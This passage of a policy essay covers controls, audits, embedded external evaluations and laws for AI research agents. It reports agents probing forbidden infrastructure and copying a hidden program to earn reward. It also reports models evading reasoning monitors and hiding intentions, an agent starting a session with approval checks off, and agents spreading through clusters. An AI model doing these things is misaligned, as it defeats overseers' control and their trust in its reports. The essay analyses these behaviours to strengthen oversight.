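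Training can also make behaviour worse. OpenAI found that the model behind most of the attack probed forbidden infrastructure more often as one of its training runs progressed. In another training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden program, copied it into its answer and earned a reward. Tighter access limits would have prevented both the break-in and the reward. Limiting access during training therefore helps produce better-behaved models, because training can't reward shortcuts the agent can't take.

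OpenAI's plan combines the two approaches. The company is adding examples of safe agent behaviour early in training and using reward models, which score a model's behaviour, to discourage unsafe actions. It is also setting levels of misbehaviour at which staff must intervene in a run. But success is hard to measure. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though mostly in tests where they were told to try.

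A model can therefore behave better on average while its remaining misbehaviour becomes harder to see. Pachocki says monitoring is getting harder because models mix their private reasoning with communication that the company has to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing anything down. Training a model against what monitors find in its reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. Pachocki told Fortune that OpenAI had designed its training to minimise that risk.

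Access limits don't require anyone to know what a model intends, so they are the safer basis for deciding what an agent may reach. OpenAI reports that in one of its replays of earlier sessions, an agent started a second coding session with approval checks switched off so that it could use a project-management tool, although it could have used the tool with the checks on. OpenAI rated this as low in severity, but even minor habits matter, and the simplest remedy is to prevent agents from starting sessions with the checks off.

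Ordinary research agents should still get the commercial harness and instructions by default, since these add little burden and most research tasks don't require removing them. But safeguards that discourage attacks can also hide what a model is able to do, so when a company tests a model's full hacking ability, it has to rely almost entirely on access limits, monitoring and a working way to stop the model.

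## Who checks that the controls work?

In Irregular's tests, four developers ran agents on machines they believed were offline, and apparently none checked. A company can find such mistakes through automated tests of its own controls, internal audits and outside reviews, none of which can replace the others.

### Tests that run all day

An automated boundary test attempts something that a control should block, and raises an alarm if the attempt succeeds. The probe that tries to reach the internet from inside a sandbox is a simple example. A company can write similar tests for each of the basic controls:

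| Control | Test | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Try to overwrite a dummy checkpoint with a read-only token | The storage system refuses |
| Approval of large runs | Submit a job whose dataset differs from the approved one | The scheduler refuses |
| Outbound traffic | Look up an outside website's name from a sandbox | No answer |
| Tamper-evident logs | Change an old entry in a test log | The next hash check fails and raises an alarm |
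| Detection of compute misuse | Run a harmless program on a GPU without booking it | The inventory flags the machine |

These tests take little effort to run and catch accidental changes quickly. If a probe runs every ten minutes, an accidental gap goes unnoticed for about ten minutes, while a yearly audit could miss it for months. Some tests should end only when a person has answered the alarm, because at OpenAI in June the response failed even though the alert worked. The results should go to a machine that agents can't reach, since an agent that controls its sandbox could fake a pass.

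But each test covers only a route that somebody thought of. A probe for direct internet access, for example, would have missed the route through OpenAI's package mirror.

A company can look for unknown ways out by having capable models try to escape, but these tests can't rule out rare escapes. Even if 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. A newer model may also succeed more often than the one tested.

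### Internal audit

Internal auditors are employees who check the work of other teams and don't run the controls themselves. They can find things that a program can't, such as whether approvers read the requests they sign, or whether last month's temporary exemption from monitoring is still in force. They should also check that the automated tests cover every cluster. Because they work for the company, they can see details that it wouldn't show an outsider.

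Auditors who check only a sample learn more about normal practice than about rare mistakes. If they examine 60 of a company's 2,000 agent credentials and find none that is too broad, as many as 100 of the 2,000 could plausibly still be too broad. A single shared credential started the trouble with OpenAI's package mirror. Auditors should therefore examine every credential that reaches model weights or a shared service, and sample only the rest.

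Internal auditors depend on the company they examine. They may share its assumptions, and a finding that delays an important training run could hurt their careers. Reporting to the board instead of the head of research reduces that pressure. But the public still has little reason to trust the result, because the company decides what to publish.

### What outside reviewers could inspect

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested models through a remote connection shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The model behind most of that attack was never meant for release, so it might never have had a pre-release test. Many risks also depend on the monitoring and procedures around a model, which an evaluator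 can't see from outside.

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues, in a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, recommend that these assessments cover at least the monitoring of agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict them, and the alignment of the models. For security controls and permissions, evaluators could do the following:

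| Subject | What evaluators could do |
|---|---|
| Permissions | Compare agents' tools and access with their tasks, and review how staff request and approve increases |
| Sandboxes | Have capable models try to escape from the sandboxes in daily use, and measure how long an escape goes unnoticed |
| Egress rules | Review what may leave, and test whether an agent that takes over a supporting service can reach the internet or other internal networks |
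| Compute credentials | Test whether agents can get processors nobody granted them, and review how the company tracks use |

Evaluators could also ask why a company applies different controls to different agents. Anthropic, for example, reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes. The question about compute is also worth asking, because in its review of four developers, METR found that some track their internal compute more thoroughly than others. However, the list is missing a check on who approves large training runs and whether the scheduler enforces their decision.

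As of September 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment of these security controls. In March of that year, one METR employee carried out the first embedded assessment of any kind, spending three weeks testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. Such reviews have found gaps in how developers monitor their agents.

Evaluators would combine direct tests, interviews and documents to check each against the others. An engineer may know, long before anyone writes it down, that many jobs share one credential. Evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer would have to explain any request it refused.

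### How often, and who hears the results

Charnock and colleagues want embedded assessments to run continuously, because agents' tools and permissions change too fast for a yearly visit. They point to American nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors, and to the largest American banks, where examiners are always on site. A serious incident or a major change should also trigger a targeted investigation.

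Evaluators who spend years in one office may become too friendly with the people they assess. Rotating them reduces this risk, but they take their knowledge of the company's systems with them, and few people are qualified to replace them. Colleagues who work elsewhere could instead review their findings from time to time. Unannounced visits, common in food and drug inspection, would make it harder for a company to tidy up beforehand, but they matter less when evaluators are there every day.

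The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every three months. The developer could remove sensitive information within narrow limits, but not findings that are merely embarrassing. The evaluators would control the rest of the text and say whether the removals affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepts and report its progress on them.

Findings would go first to a senior employee formally responsible for safety. If that person didn't resolve a serious problem, evaluators could take it to an oversight body, such as the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI or the Long-Term Benefit Trust at Anthropic. As the practice matures, the paper proposes adding a government body for cases where the company's own oversight fails. Without that step, only people within the company or its governing bodies would have the power to act on a finding.

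Evaluators may learn a developer's trade secrets, and a court can demand the evaluators' records, so developers have reasons to hesitate before inviting them in. A court ordered the bank Capital One, for example, to hand over a consultant's report on a security breach. While assessments are voluntary, developers that invite evaluators in take on risks that more secretive rivals avoid. This is a good argument for requiring assessments of every large developer.

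### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, the chief executives of both companies promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

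OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of two of OpenAI's assessors.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, with selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety cases |
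| What the company may remove from reports | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |

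METR may say publicly whether it considers a removal justified, according to the Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

These terms don't necessarily apply to everything METR does at Anthropic. For its November report on how much AI speeds up the company's research, METR worked under an agreement that let Anthropic remove any non-public information. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on what Anthropic had removed.

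OpenAI's terms are much tighter. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment and will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, so the company can't withhold them from its own oversight body.

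The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit on checks of research agents, because they may run on models the company never releases. Under Transluce's terms, it could not publish its findings about a model like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo Research's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

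In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of the September promise. That conclusion seems right, and Transluce's own description supports it.

A bigger problem is that none of the announced assessment plans centres on basic controls such as agents' credentials, the network rules and the approval of training runs. At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and has a preliminary agreement to test the company's monitoring again. Apollo Research will study whether models try to subvert their developers' control, Transluce will review alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. METR's broader access at Anthropic could cover the basic controls, but Anthropic hasn't promised that it will.

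Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators test specific safety claims by the developer. This approach would suit the basic controls well, because a claim such as "no research sandbox can reach the internet" is easy to state and possible to disprove. Evaluators need expertise as well as access. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, also stressed the need for repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes.

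Evaluators who find a hole in a sandbox should give the company time to close it before they publish it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A fixed deadline would keep a slow repair from delaying the report indefinitely.

### What the law requires

**California's SB 53** clearly covers models a company uses only internally. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must also publish a safety framework explaining how they manage this risk, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, and how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders.

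The law doesn't prescribe any of the basic controls. A developer chooses and describes its own measures, and can be fined for not following them. The state sees the summaries, but the public doesn't, because they are exempt from California's public records law.

According to Charnock and colleagues, **Illinois's SB 315** requires large developers to publish a similar framework and hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements for it. The audit can cover internal agents if the framework does. The provisions Charnock and colleagues quote don't name any particular control, so an auditor could catch a company breaking its own rules but might have no grounds to object that the rules are weak.

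**The EU's AI Act** requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to protect the models and their physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which comes closer to the basic controls than either state law. Signatories agree to restrict and monitor access to unreleased weights and to sandbox models, because the Code treats a model that steals its own weights or commits sabotage as a kind of insider threat. Signatories also agree to have independent external evaluators test their models. The Code doesn't require an inventory of GPU use or approval of training runs by several people.

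Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers agents in research. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, and that some lawyers consider such testing exempt.

Although a test in which agents break into real companies affects the real world, an accidental escape may not count as real-world testing under the Act, because its rules on such testing are about planned trials. The exemption looks strongest for a model that nobody outside the company will ever use, and weaker for one already on sale that also does the company's research, because the company is then using a finished product. The Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as this month,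 according to a Reuters account of Bloomberg's reporting on December 4. The investigations may help settle the question.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September, is voluntary. Anthropic notes that signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

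Those standards could cover internal agents and require specific controls, but for now the accord requires none of the basic ones. Its pledge on auditors is also loose enough that a company could keep it without any outsider examining its credentials or firewalls. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, although the assessments mostly concern alignment and monitoring.

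### RAND's security levels as a yardstick

An auditor needs a standard to measure a company against. RAND, an American research organisation, proposed one for the protection of model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a company could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Approximate scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
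| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's security levels make companies' claims comparable. A company that claims level 3 has to show that it could resist a skilled criminal group, which is much more specific than saying "we protect our weights well". RAND's recommended measures overlap with the basic controls. They include keeping few copies of the weights, limiting who can read them and, at the highest level, physically limiting how fast data can leave.

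But the levels are about theft of model weights, and an agent can do great damage without stealing them, for example by poisoning a dataset or starting an unapproved training run. A company could reach level 4 and still let any research agent overwrite the training data for its next model.

The scale is also based on human attackers, who need salaries and time. Agents cost little to copy and work quickly. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters within hours, even though they started as outsiders. A research agent at its own developer starts with valid credentials and perhaps a good reason to load the weights.

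Level 3 includes insiders, but employees differ from agents. A company can check an employee's background, and the threat of prison may deter them. Thousands of agents can run on the same model and share the same flaw, so one planted instruction might compromise many of them at once.

For agents, an auditor could instead measure the most damage one hijacked agent could do before somebody stopped it. For the agent in the fine-tuning example, the auditor could get most of the answer from the permission list. The auditor could do the same for the agent with the broadest access in the company, and then for all the agents that share its model.
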